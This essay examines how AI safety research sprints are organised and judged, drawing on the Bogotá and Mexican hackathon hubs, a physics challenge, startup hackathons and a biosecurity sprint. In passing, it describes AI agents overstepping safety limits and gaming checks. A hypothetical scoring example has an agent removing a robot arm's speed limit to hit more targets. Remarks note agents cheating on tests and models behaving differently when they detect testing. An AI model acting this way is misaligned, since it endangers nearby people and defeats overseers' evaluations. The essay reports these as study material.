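- Learning and generalisation: why training favours some solutions over others, and why large networks cope with new data better than traditional statistics would predict.
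- The structure of data: what picture of the world a network builds from its data, and how that picture can get goals or causes wrong.
- Bounds on behaviour: what anyone can prove or estimate about harmful actions that happen very rarely.
- Scale: why performance improves smoothly as models grow while some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

Sudden changes in learning are a good example of a problem that physicists can recognise. A small network trained to add hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, may memorise all its training examples and still get nearly every new sum wrong. If training continues for long enough, it can abruptly start getting the new sums right as well, which researchers call grokking.

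To a physicist, this looks like a phase transition, such as water freezing. Water stays liquid as the temperature falls steadily, then changes completely within a narrow range. Physicists typically study a phase transition by looking for a quantity that is near zero on one side of the change and clearly above zero on the other, and by checking whether the change becomes sharper as the system gets larger. A weekend team could run a similar test by training small networks of several sizes on different amounts of data and plotting how well each does on new sums. The result matters for safety because earlier tests would give little warning of a dangerous ability that appeared this suddenly.

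A model's results can jump suddenly on a graph even when its underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*. It completes the task with probability *p*²⁰, which is about 1 per cent at *p* = 0.8, 36 per cent at 0.95 and 82 per cent at 0.99. A physicist who mistakes this jump for a phase transition could easily spend the weekend trying to explain it as one.

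Measuring rare behaviour is a more practical problem. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 representative requests and it never does anything catastrophic. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 catastrophes in a billion requests. To lower the bound to one in a billion by testing alone, they would need three billion tests without a failure.

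Physicists often need to estimate events that almost never happen in a simulation. One method is to push the simulation towards the event and then correct for the push. Another is to measure milder events and extrapolate to the extreme ones. Both could help with AI systems, but they rest on assumptions that may fail. Extreme outcomes may be much more common than a bell curve predicts, or people may use a model in situations the tests didn't cover. The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is in a test, a problem with no real equivalent in physics.

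### Two tracks and several warnings

Participants could choose between two tracks. In the project track, teams made an ordinary sprint submission based on the starter material or their own idea. The organisers mainly expected small theoretical advances or evidence for or against an existing idea. They aimed this track at people who had already run experiments on neural networks or had a research agenda linking physics and AI.

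The exploration track required only writing, so physicists who had never trained a neural network could take part. A team could propose a new physics-based approach to a safety problem, or review the literature connecting an idea in physics with one in computer science. The organisers also hoped an exploration team would pair up with a project team, so that one group's idea would be tested by Sunday.

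This seems a sensible way to accommodate participants with different levels of experience. The invitation to LessWrong readers predicted that people with expertise in both fields would benefit most, while the notice to a machine learning mailing list required no experience in AI safety. The writing track gave people without that experience something to do. However, a written proposal is harder to judge than an experiment because its ideas haven't been tested, and language models now make it very easy to produce a fluent one. An organiser repeating the format might ask each exploration team to name one result that would show its idea to be wrong.

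The organisers acknowledged the risks of loose analogy. They asked participants to consider which questions physics can't answer, and when intuition from physics should challenge an assumption about AI instead of supporting it. They also asked "When are cows really spherical?", a reference to the old joke about a physicist who simplifies a farm problem by assuming that cows are spheres. Applied to AI, the question is when a simple approximation of a network can be trusted and when a small model stops being a guide to a large one.

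They warned that words such as "universality", "causality" and "locality" have precise meanings in physics that may not carry over. Universality, for instance, means that very different materials follow the same mathematical laws near a transition. Similar-looking learning curves from two networks are far from enough to establish that. Such warnings matter more in a sprint than in a university department, where a colleague has months to notice the mistake. A short talk by a mentor about an analogy that failed would probably help more than a list of cautions in the announcement.

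It is hard to know how well the challenge worked, because there seem to be no public figures on how many participants were physicists or on what they did afterwards. The same is true of a June 2024 hackathon on computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. That hackathon started from a particular method, so a comparison with the 2025 challenge would have helped anyone choosing between the two approaches.

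The organisers' interest in physics lasted. PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), has since set up a research division that applies statistical physics to interpretability. Two of its three team leaders, Dmitry Vaintrob and Andrew Mack, had been mentors at the challenge. But according to PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID*, the division's leadership came from a group of affiliated researchers whom the organisation had hired to test possible directions. The people who set the problems were already in the field, so their later work is no evidence that the weekend brought anyone new into it.

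### Asking for companies

The Mexican participants who came to build a product had misunderstood what a research sprint was, but would have been well prepared for a startup hackathon. Many engineers know how to turn a vague need into something that works, but far fewer know how to choose a research question. A company can also employ engineers who would never get a research job.

Apart Research tried this in 2024 with the investor Juniper Ventures and several founders, and received 101 sign-ups and 11 entries. Each entry was a four-page report on the problem, why the solution should work, its main risks, and any experiment or demonstration the team had completed. Apart set three conditions for a company to do good: its profits must come from making AI safer, it must have enough technical depth to influence how companies deploy advanced AI, and it must not compete with the companies building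 advanced AI.

The leading entries varied a good deal. One team proposed a cryptographic identity for every AI model, so that people could trace an action to the system responsible. Another wanted to supply human feedback and training scenarios for robots. A third planned a website where companies would post safety problems and pay outsiders to solve them.

Some of the reviewers' comments were technical, such as Esben Kran's question about whether an attacker could forge the identities, but many were about customers. Kran doubted that a robotics company would let an outside supplier train its robots unless the supplier did it much better, because that training is one of the company's main assets. Minh Nguyen, who had launched a similar prize website two years earlier, warned that the supply of paying problems runs out quickly because the AI safety community is small. A reviewer of another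 project, for verifying human-made content, recommended long interviews with possible buyers.

These are good questions, but a team can't answer them by writing code all weekend. A startup hackathon therefore wastes some of the engineers' skill unless the organisers bring in potential customers as well as researchers. A hospital's security manager, for example, could tell a team in ten minutes that nobody would buy its product.

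*Hacking away at p(doom)* describes a hackathon that chose its participants much more strictly. Prince and Josh, the organisers, were interns at Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people found startups, and had two weeks to prepare. They called it an "AI security" hackathon because they thought "safety" would appeal to fewer people. More than 160 people registered. The organisers held calls with the most promising to look for potential founders, and limited attendance to about 30. Judges looked only at whether the core of the product worked and ignored attractive interfaces.

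Apart usually does the reverse, admitting people freely and selecting afterwards. Selecting people first makes sense if mentors and investors have only one day. But calls for founders will favour people who are good at talking about their plans, and a capable engineer who has never pitched anything may not get in.

Prince and Josh argue for startups by defining impact as magnitude times direction. They think people in AI safety worry a great deal about direction (whether their work helps at all) and too little about magnitude. A charity can grow only as fast as its donors allow, whereas a successful company can raise far more money from investors and hire quickly. Existing safety organisations can't employ everyone who wants to work on the problem, so new ones are needed.

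The main objection also follows from the formula. If the direction turns out to be wrong, a company that grows quickly does more harm than a charity that stays small. Prince and Josh admit that keeping the profit motive in line with safety is difficult. They note that several safety companies already exist and that some funders want to support more. This shows that such companies can raise money, but not that they reduce the risk of catastrophe.

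Apart's first condition is hard to meet in practice. A company that monitors AI agents earns more as its customers use more agents, including where it might be wiser not to. If it tests models for the firms that build them, it has some reason not to be the strictest tester on the market. Auditors and credit rating agencies face much the same pressure, but a founder should still think about it before taking an investor's money.

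Commercial pressure was already visible in one of the weekend proposals. The team behind the website for safety problems planned to start with risks short of catastrophe, because these would attract more participants, and to take on harder areas later. This makes business sense, but it might lead a company founded to prevent catastrophes to spend its first five years on something else. Kran also noticed that the problems a company can safely give to strangers may not be the ones most worth solving.

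Defensive technology avoids some of this. A tool that finds a weakness in a water company's network has a clear customer, who wants the same thing as the public. Engineers can also test a prototype against a simulated attack within the weekend. This may help explain why Apart and BlueDot's defensive hackathon of November 2025 drew more than 1,000 participants by Apart's count. The headcount is not evidence that the prototypes worked. Attackers can also often use tools built to help defenders find weaknesses.

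Apart counted two private projects among the successes of its 2024 hackathon. The teams had asked Apart not to publish their work, and Apart hoped the projects would become companies. It wrote this two weeks after the event, far too early to know whether they would. Founders have good reasons for secrecy, but it prevents other people from checking the idea or building on it. Organisers could at least ask every team, before it goes private, to agree to a short interview a year later about whether the company exists, who pays it, and whether it still works on its original problem.

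## Running the weekend online and in local hubs

Even with a problem that suits her, our robotics engineer has only about 48 hours to understand it, find teammates, get some code running and write up a result. How far she gets depends a good deal on choices the organisers made weeks earlier. Most advice on these choices comes from people who have run many events and remember what went wrong. They have rarely compared different ways of running an event, so their advice is mostly untested.

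### Why two days

Esben Kran, replying to Yixiong's account of the Georgia Tech track, advised organisers to make events at least two days long. Apart had tried a few one-day events, which worked well only for brainstorming. Teams need time to try ideas and discard them. Many have no working code on Sunday morning, and some don't have a project idea either, but one of these teams may still submit the winning project.

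Events longer than a weekend have different problems. People who have to work on Monday stay away because they assume that someone with free weekdays will win. Kran also found that people who get three weeks spend much less time on their project than people who get one weekend, though he gave no figures and thought prizes could change this.

Drawing on five years of studying hackathons and helping to run them, Nolte, Pe-Than and colleagues (2020) also suggest, in *How to organize a hackathon*, a rule of thumb of about 48 hours of working time, spread over several days. They are less sure about working through the night. It gives teams more hours, but people get less done that night and the next morning, and those with families often can't do it. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the venue open and holding a dinner to mark the end of the day.

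Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, describes 12 people staying until five in the morning to finish their reports. Working through the night favours people who can easily go without sleep, and mid-career engineers with children seldom can. A local event can move the deadline to Sunday evening. This is harder for a global event, because eight in the evening in Bogotá is three in the morning in Cape Town, but organisers could set a separate deadline for each region.

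### Starter material and a template

Kran's test for starter code is whether a newcomer can copy it to her computer, type two commands and have a project worth submitting. A notebook that runs in a web browser works just as well. She then needs only a small change to make the project her own. Suppose the starter code measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests in English. A team in Harare could translate the requests into Shona and have a new result by Saturday lunchtime, leaving a day and a half to find out why the refusal rates differ.

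Kran wrote that Apart rarely if ever sees teams submit the example as their own work. A likelier problem is that a dozen teams starting from the same code may ask nearly the same question, so several small examples are probably better than one large one. Coding agents can now do most of the installation that used to take up Friday night, but the examples still give newcomers an idea of how big their question should be.

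Kran recommends a submission template for similar reasons. Teams spend much of the weekend working in the document they will hand in, so it should contain everything they need to know about the submission. A heading for limitations, for example, reminds programmers that they are writing up an experiment, not launching an app. Organisers should also publish the scoring criteria early, because teams use them to decide what to work on. If organisers send out the template, ideas and criteria before the event, participants can arrive on Friday knowing what they will work on and with whom.

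### Forming teams around ideas

Many participants come alone, and Apart has tried several ways of matching them. According to Kran, the best is to have people post ideas before the event and let teams form around them online, which worked better than matching people by background. This is plausible, because a physicist, a lawyer and a programmer matched for their different backgrounds may spend Saturday looking for a question that all three care about.

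Nolte and colleagues describe a way to form teams when everyone is in one building. People pitch their ideas and pin them to the wall on large sheets of paper, and everyone else walks around and discusses the ideas with them. People whose ideas attract nobody drop them and join other teams. Three to six members is a good size, because larger teams spend too much of the weekend coordinating. Settling the teams beforehand saves time, but the teams then hardly talk to each other during the event and miss the chance to improve their ideas face to face. Nolte and colleagues advise organisers to supply projects for newcomers who know too little to propose anything feasible.

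The Bogotá hub did not publish who was coming or what they wanted to build, which made team formation on Friday confusing. One participant dropped out partly because he couldn't tell who would be good to work with. Gelves wants a public board of participants and projects next time. The board should probably describe the people as well as the projects, since the participant who left was looking for people more than for an idea.

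Late additions to a team can also go wrong. *In-person, Online and Back Again* (Affia-Jomants, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2025) examines three hybrid hackathons, where some people take part in person and others join online. One team took on two extra members but never worked out what to give them to do, and neither came to the final presentation.

### Talks and mentor hours

Nolte and colleagues advise organisers against scheduling talks all weekend, because each talk takes time from the project and may tempt a team to change its idea again. They suggest a keynote at the start, with other material that teams can look up when they need it. In line with this advice, Apart Research's *HackTalk* listing for the June event advertises a first-day online talk of 20 to 30 minutes plus questions, with a recording for anyone who misses it. Bogotá had six speakers in person and scheduled them around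 lunch.

Organizers can also hold introductory talks before the weekend. Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026), in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, are sure that the talks they held in the preceding months improved participants' proposals. They had no comparison group, but someone who has heard of prompt injection in April will probably make better use of the Friday evening in June.

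The opening matters more than the rest of the programme, and in Bogotá it went badly. Gelves had slept too little that week and handed the opening remarks to an early-career volunteer without checking them. An AI had written the remarks, and neither they nor the recorded introduction to technical AI safety that followed engaged the audience. Gelves thinks this may have lowered attendance for the rest of the weekend. People who came out of curiosity could easily have decided that evening not to return.

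Nolte and colleagues suggest at least one mentor for every ten participants. Teams need mentors most at the beginning, to narrow the project, and again near the end, when things break. Mexico had six mentors for 65 people, and Bogotá had nine for 33. But Bogotá's strongest technical mentors were available only online, and technical teams told Gelves they needed more in-person help. Nolte and colleagues also strongly prefer mentors on site, because a mentor on a video call can't easily see that a team is confused or quietly giving up.

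Newcomers are often shy about asking for help. For this reason, the organisers of one hybrid hackathon that Affia-Jomants and colleagues observed scheduled check-ins, at which a mentor had to visit each team. The check-ins ran through Discord, a chat platform, and some teams that had formed in person got no mentor because they never registered on it. At another event, the mentors walked around the room offering help, which did little for people at home. One online participant said that only the organiser assigned to the online side had helped. An organiser could avoid both problems by keeping one list of all online and in-person teams, with a named mentor for each.

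Mentor hours also have to suit participants' time zones. Nine in the morning in Guadalajara is ten at night in Hanoi, so some people are bound to miss a single daily session. The third event in the study ran several sessions a day between 08:00 and 21:30 UTC, each led by an organiser who could help. Even then, some participants could not find a convenient time.

### Bogotá: from 179 applicants to 11 reports

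The Global South AI Safety Hackathon ran from 19 to 21 June 2026, online and in 17 hubs. The hubs varied widely in what they offered. The Bengaluru hub had a campus for all three days. The hub in Lusaka, Zambia, scheduled virtual sessions on the 19th and 21st and met in person only on the 20th (Apart Research, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka*, 2026). A Bolivian organiser planned to stream Apart's keynotes and mentoring sessions to a local workspace (Apart Research, *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, 2026).

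Bogotá was one of the more ambitious hubs. Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, began organising it six weeks beforehand and rented a large house where people could work at any hour and visitors from other cities could sleep. The hub had 179 applicants for roughly 40 places, and only one came through its LinkedIn advertisements. Each applicant had to name a specific problem and say how they would start on it. Gelves now thinks the answers predict the quality of a submission better than credentials do. That could well be right, but the post gives no figures to test it.

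| Stage at the Bogotá hub | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 179 |
| Accepted | about 60 |
| Came on Friday | 33 |
| Still working on Sunday | 24 |
| Submitted a report | 25 |

The 25 people produced 11 reports. Three quarters of those who came on Friday submitted something, which is a high rate for an event where most had never done AI safety research. Far more people dropped out earlier, between acceptance and arrival. Gelves advises other organisers to accept 50 per cent more people than they have room for, but Bogotá did that and still had seven empty places. At the same rate of no-shows, filling 40 places would have taken about 73 acceptances. But Colombia held a national election that Sunday, so an ordinary weekend might need fewer.

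The hub lacked basics such as reliable internet and computing credits, so participants used their own mobile data and paid to rent processors. Gelves had also paid in advance for meals for 40 people. These problems are not hard to fix, but a newcomer who has to spend her own money to finish an experiment may well choose a smaller one.

The 16 people at the hub who answered Apart's survey rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 9.3 out of 10 on average. The average across all 31 Colombian respondents was 9.4, so the 15 who weren't at the hub must have averaged about 9.5. By this measure, attending the hub brought no benefit. Both groups had finished the weekend and chosen to fill in the survey, so the scores leave out most of those who gave up.

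### Mérida and Guadalajara: from demos to questions

AI Safety México ran its two hubs with six organisers and about three months of preparation. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended: 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. These newcomers submitted 19 projects.

Suppose a team worries that a chatbot behaves badly when people write to it in Mexican slang. With the "industry MVP mindset" that the organisers met on the first day, the team would build a filter and be happy when the demonstration worked on Sunday. A research team would first measure how often the chatbot misbehaves and whether slang makes it worse than standard Spanish does. The filter may be useful, but only the research team would learn something that other people can check and use. One of the Mexican projects, Slang Bypass, was a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for failures in regional Spanish.

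After the practice hackathon exposed the habit, mentors kept working with the teams all weekend. Montalvo and colleagues credit this with keeping the teams on their research questions when they might have settled for a demo. Daniel Hernández, who mentored in Guadalajara, reports that by the end teams could explain where their solution broke and what they had assumed. Mentors elsewhere could try the same correction by asking each team on Friday what result would surprise them, since a team that is only building a product usually has no answer.

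Of the 19 Mexican projects, one ranked in the top fifth of all 216 submissions and four ranked in the top half. If the projects had been average, about four would have been in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. The ranking suggests that experience mattered quite a lot, although the organisers concluded that it mattered less than they had expected. They reasonably consider the result notable for a group of beginners.

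### Did teams in hub cities do better?

A table in Gelves's post lists how many projects came from each hub city and how many of those ranked in the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent. It is the best public data for comparing hubs with online participation.

Of the 216 projects, 129 came from the 17 hub cities and 87 came from elsewhere.

| | Projects | In the top 22 | In the top 43 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
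| Hub cities | 129 | 10 (8%) | 30 (23%) | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 87 | 12 (14%) | 13 (15%) | 4 |

Projects from hub cities were about one and a half times as likely as projects from elsewhere to reach the top fifth, but projects from elsewhere were nearly twice as likely to reach the top tenth. Someone could therefore argue for or against hubs by citing only one of these figures.

Neither gap is large enough to mean much. If location made no difference, hub cities would have supplied about 13 of the top 22 projects and 26 of the top 43, so the actual counts differ by three or four projects. Chance would produce gaps at least this large roughly one time in five. Bogotá produced four of the ten hub projects in the top tenth. The other 16 cities placed 6 of their 118 projects there, or 5 per cent.

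Hub cities supplied 20 of the 21 projects ranked 23rd to 43rd. A random draw would give a result that lopsided less than once in a thousand tries, and it is hard to think of a benefit of working in person that would help projects reach the second tenth of the ranking but not the first. Perhaps many projects tied near the cut-off, so that the top fifth contained more than 43. Until someone explains this pattern, the hubs' apparent advantage in the top fifth deserves little weight.

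Even if the counts are right, they compare cities rather than ways of working. The locations are the ones participants reported, except in Bogotá, where Gelves counted only teams at the house. A project by someone who worked alone at home in New Delhi therefore counts as a hub project. The New Delhi hub, which had the most projects (21), advertised only one in-person date, so its teams probably did much of their work elsewhere. The hub total can also be too low. Montalvo and colleagues report 19 Mexican projects, but Gelves's table has only 14 for Mérida and Guadalajara. Only three Mexican participants were online, so even if each submitted alone, at least two hub projects are missing from the total.

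Selection is a harder problem, because differences between hub and online participants could easily hide an effect of working at a hub or be mistaken for one. The Bogotá hub accepted about one applicant in three and favoured people who already knew something about AI safety. The Mexican hubs took mostly students from two universities. Nobody has published a description of the online participants, who may have included experienced researchers who didn't need a hub.

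Popular hubs could get much better evidence on whether working in person improves reports by drawing lots for places. Bogotá, for example, had far more applicants than places. An organiser there could first admit the clearly strongest applicants, then draw lots among those who seem about equally good and ask the losers to take part online. Judges would score reports from the winners and losers of the draw without knowing where the teams had worked. One hub would have too few people for this comparison, but 17 hubs using the same method might have enough.

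### Was Bogotá lucky?

Four of Bogotá's 11 projects were in the top 22, which looks impressive because only about one would be expected by chance. If someone had singled out Bogotá before seeing the results, the probability of its projects doing this well by luck would be about 1.7 per cent.

But this hub drew attention only because it did well, and any of the 17 could have done so. The probability that at least one would get a result this surprising by luck can be as high as 17 × 1.7 per cent, or a little under 30 per cent, so by this measure luck is a good explanation.

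Bogotá's case is stronger if one counts prizes. Its teams received four of Apart's 13 recognitions, two wins and two honourable mentions. By the same calculation, the probability of a result this good by luck is about 0.2 per cent for a single hub and up to 4 per cent for the best of 17. However, Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so the Colombian teams could win without beating teams from other regions. Picking the most favourable of several measures after seeing the results also makes luck look less likely than it was.

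The house is only one possible reason for the result, which may also have been luck. Gelves credits the impressive list of judges and speakers with attracting strong applicants, and the application question helped pick the best prepared. Mentoring is a less likely reason. Gelves believed that Bogotá was the only hub with expert mentors all weekend, but the Mexican hubs also had mentors throughout, and their projects ranked much lower.

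The closest we have to a fair comparison is within Colombia. At the Bogotá hub, 2 of 11 projects won. Of the 6 other Colombian projects, 1 won, and its team worked remotely from Cali. The rates are almost the same, but the numbers are tiny.

### What research on remote work adds

Studies of other online hackathons offer some evidence, though they rest largely on interviews. Mendes, Richard and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-technical constraints and affordances of virtual collaboration*, followed ten teams at four online events in 2020. Some teams kept an audio call open while they worked so that anyone could ask a question, which partly replaced sharing a room. Contact with people outside the team was harder to replace. Teams had to book mentors, the conversations were short, and casual contact with other teams disappeared. However, the online format let people take part around a job, a birthday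 or a wedding.

*Improving Productivity through Corporate Hackathons* (2021) reports similar results at two large organisations that moved their internal hackathons online. Employees said they still built good prototypes, but they worked fewer hours because they logged off when their own part was done, and fewer came when attendance was voluntary. This should concern organisers of remote sprints, where attendance is always voluntary and a newcomer who logs off on Saturday may not come back.

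Research on published science is much larger in scale and further from a weekend. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the papers it built on. The score is

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

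where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *b* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite only its references. If 30 later papers cite it alone, 10 cite it with its references and 60 cite only the references, D is 0.2. Anything above zero counts as disruptive.

Lin and colleagues found that 28 per cent of papers by teams in one place were disruptive, compared with 22 per cent for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap came from other differences between the teams. After they adjusted for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors, the shares were 20.4 and 19.5 per cent.

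Even this small gap may no longer apply. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared teams before and after their members moved apart. It found an average penalty of about two percentage points, but the penalty faded in the 2010s and turned into an advantage as video calls and shared documents spread.

The score is also suspect. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that it falls mechanically as a paper's reference list gets longer. A longer list makes it more likely that a later paper will also cite one of the references, which moves that later paper from *a* to *b*. When Huang and Xie evened out the length of the lists, the well-known finding that small teams are more disruptive reversed. They tested team size, not distance, so the remote penalty may remain after the same correction. But a gap of one percentage point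 could easily disappear if remote teams cite more papers.

Lin and colleagues also analysed nearly 90,000 papers whose authors had stated who did what, a comparison that doesn't depend on the score. The same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63 per cent of cases when their team was in one place and 51 per cent when it was not. Their share in performing experiments hardly changed. Distance also made a prominent scientist and a little-known one less likely to conceive the research together. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) quotes the sociologist Erin Leahey, who suggests that data analysis suits remote work because people can divide it into separate tasks.

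This applies to a weekend sprint better than the figures on breakthroughs do. Nobody expects a sprint report to overturn a field, but every team has to choose a question, usually with a newcomer who is unsure whether her ideas are any good. That choice seems to suffer when the team works remotely. An online team should probably spend Friday evening on a call choosing the question together, and divide up the experiments only afterwards. A mentor who joins the call should ask the newcomer what she thinks before offering a view.

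Many people, though, can only join a sprint online. The winning team from Cali would have had to travel to Bogotá to work at a hub, and our robotics engineer may have nobody to look after her children. Including them would be worth a small loss in the quality of ideas.

### Organisers run out of time

The hubs were cheap, at about $104 per participant in Bogotá and $35 in Mexico, partly because the organisers were unpaid. Gelves did most of the hands-on work in Bogotá on nights and weekends while working full-time. AI agents helped a great deal before the event by building the website, finding community chat groups and drafting messages for them. Automated emails also went to about 50 professors.

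Follow-up after the weekend is harder to delegate. Gelves has held a reunion picnic, met participants one to one, and posted entry-level opportunities every day in a chat group. People want to continue their projects, but a part-time volunteer can't support them all. Even an hour a month with each of the 33 people who came on the first day would take most of a working week. Gelves concludes that organiser time limited the hub more than talent or money did.

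The post ends with a request for funding to do this work full time, so Gelves has a reason to stress the point, but it is still convincing. The Mexican team also relied entirely on volunteers, and the worst hour of the Bogotá weekend happened because its main organiser was too tired to check a talk. More money would help mainly if it paid for someone's time. Funding for a bigger venue or larger prizes may only give the same exhausted person more to organise.

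## Judging the submissions

Once the reports are in, the judges rank the projects so that the organisers can award prizes. They also look for people the organisers should keep helping, a step that Apart Research calls "output-based filtering".

The best person to invite may not be on the team with the best project. Suppose the winners are three researchers at a robotics company who ran an elegant experiment, but who have demanding jobs and only wanted an interesting weekend. The team in thirtieth place submits a muddled report with one very good page, in which our robotics engineer explains why their first result was an error. She would happily take unpaid leave to continue. If the organisers invite only the top ten teams, the three winners will decline and the organisers will never speak to the engineer.

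The two jobs also differ in how much harm a mistake does. Giving $1,000 to the second-best project does little harm. Inviting the wrong person can waste months of a mentor's time, and when a good researcher never hears back, nobody notices the mistake. So it makes sense to make the two decisions separately, and Apart partly does. A month after the Global South sprint of June 2026, Gelves reported that Apart had announced the winners but was still choosing people for its research programmes. Each team member who wants to continue to Apart's Studio must also apply individually.

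Apart chose one of the 19 Mexican projects, a proposal for regulating AI in a middle power, for its Fellowship. Only one Mexican project ranked in the top fifth (the top 43), and AI Safety México doesn't say which. If it wasn't the regulation proposal, Apart chose a project from outside that group.

Even the prizes in June did not follow the scores exactly. In Gelves's table, Da Nang's only project ranked in the top 5 per cent but won nothing, while a lower-ranked project from Ho Chi Minh City received an honourable mention. Apart divided the six winning places by region, but that can't explain this case, because both cities are in Vietnam. Perhaps the organisers also wanted a spread of topics. A funder shouldn't assume that the recognised projects had the highest scores.

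### Scoring one weekend project

In his advice to other organisers, Esben Kran gave the three criteria that Apart usually adapts to each event. Judges ask whether the project advances the topic, whether it helps with AI safety more broadly, and whether the work is sound and reproducible. At a sprint on the security of AI agents, the second criterion became whether a world with superintelligence would be even slightly safer if someone fully carried out the project.

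Suppose our engineer's team asks an AI agent to repair a simulated robot arm that keeps missing its targets. The arm has a speed limit to protect people nearby. In 12 of 40 repairs, the agent removes the limit because a faster arm reaches more targets in time. Two judges score the team's report out of five on each criterion.

| Criterion | Judge who studies AI agents | Judge who builds robots |
|---|---|---|
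| Advance on the topic | 2 | 5 |
| Value for AI safety | 4 | 2 |
| Method and reproducibility | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

The first judge has seen many agents cheat on tests and learns little from another case, but worries about agents that control machines. The second has never seen anyone test this on a robot, but thinks no factory would install a repair without checking it. The judges disagree about everything, but their totals are nearly the same, so an organiser who looks only at totals would think they agree.

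Their marks for method differ because the criterion combines several questions. Kran's version covers how well the team did the work, whether the code is available, and whether the result would hold in other cases. The first judge ran the code and found that it worked, while the second noticed that the team had tested only one arm with one fault. Both are right, and separate marks for each question would have shown this. Neither mark reflects the small sample, which means the true rate could be anywhere between about 18 and 45 per cent.

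The second criterion is the hardest to apply, since nobody can check a guess about a world with superintelligence. It is also a poor guide to newcomers' ability, because they may not yet know which problems the field considers important. If the main aim is to find people, method probably deserves more weight, because a newcomer can show on her first weekend that she checks her results.

### How far judges agree

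The best evidence on agreement between judges comes from scientific peer review. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the organisers' findings: half of the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

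If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would reject about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. With real reviewers, the committees rejected half of each other's choices, which is only a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement.

Sprint judges might do better, because weekend projects vary widely in quality and the weakest are easy to spot. They might also do worse, because they come from more varied fields and have less time. At one earlier Apart sprint, the awards ceremony came about two and a half days after the deadline.

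Adding judges makes the scores more reliable. If, as at NeurIPS, half of the variation in one judge's scores reflects real differences between projects, that share rises to *k*/(*k* + 1) for the average score of *k* independent judges. The table applies this to a project that is truly better than 95 per cent of the field, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The last column uses the 100 teams and 40 judges planned for the biosecurity sprint.

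| Judges per project | Variation due to real differences | Chance that the project reaches the top tenth | Reports per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 61% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 83% | about 70% | 12.5 |

Three judges per project seems a reasonable compromise. At half an hour per report, each volunteer would work for nearly four hours. Even with three judges, a project this good would miss the top tenth about four times in ten, so an organiser looking for people should read well below the prizewinners. Results from a single judge, such as Yixiong's finding that six of Georgia Tech's 16 entries were solid, deserve even less confidence.

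Apart could easily measure how much its judges agree. Two groups of judges could score the same 30 reports independently, and Apart could then publish how often they chose the same top five.

### The biosecurity sprint

At the AI × Biosecurity hackathon in April 2026, the judges also had to consider whether a project could help someone do harm. Apart, BlueDot and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub ran the event, which had four tracks: screening orders for synthetic DNA, securing the machines that make it, early warning of pandemics, and tools for people who work in biosecurity. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues described the safeguards before the event, so their account doesn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

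The organisers first ruled out proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. They planned a session during the event on responsible disclosure and recognising potentially dangerous information. After the event, they planned to review each submission before publishing it and withhold any code or data that made misuse easier. More than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations, some supplied by the track sponsors, scored the submissions on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity.

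Ruling out tracks is probably the strongest of these safeguards, because it applies before anyone has done the dangerous work. It matters especially at events for newcomers, who may not realise that a result is hazardous. According to Kamil Alaa's announcement, for example, participants needed no experience in biosecurity. Ruling out tracks also prevents some useful defensive research, at least at public events.

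A review after the deadline can come too late, because a team may already have put its code online or shown its results at the closing presentations. Organisers could ask teams to keep everything private until the review is over. They could also have one or two specialists check each report before the other judges see it, since 40 people is already a large audience for dangerous material.

Safety also conflicts with the usual demand for reproducible work. If the organisers hold back the code, outsiders can't repeat the experiment, so a trusted judge should run it privately to confirm the result. The best teams were due to present posters at a security workshop, which gave both teams and organisers a reason to want impressive results made public. Whoever decides on publication should therefore have no stake in the posters. A team whose work stays private should get a letter describing what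 it did, so that being careful doesn't leave its members with less to show employers.

### What a report shows when an agent writes the code

An AI agent can now supply much of the code and presentation that judges used as evidence of a team's skill. A few years ago, a working program at the end of a weekend was good evidence that someone on the team could program, and judges also learned something from careful presentation. When Apart Research published comments on its AI x Democracy sprint in 2024, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier praised one project for its execution, clear write-up and careful documentation.

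Some organisers even hand out AI tools. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sponsored the practice hackathon that opened the Mexican event. Providing these tools is sensible, since researchers use them in their jobs and newcomers should learn to use them well, but judges then need to know what the participant contributed.

A 2025 San Francisco hackathon, co-hosted by METR, tried to measure how much difference AI tools make. According to the organisers' page for *Man vs. Machine*, participants first formed teams, and the organisers then drew lots to decide which half could use AI. The teams had eight hours to build a product. According to The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted*, more than 100 programmers took part in 37 teams. Three teams from each side reached the final. A team with AI won with a code review tool, and a team without AI came second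 with a writing tool for authors.

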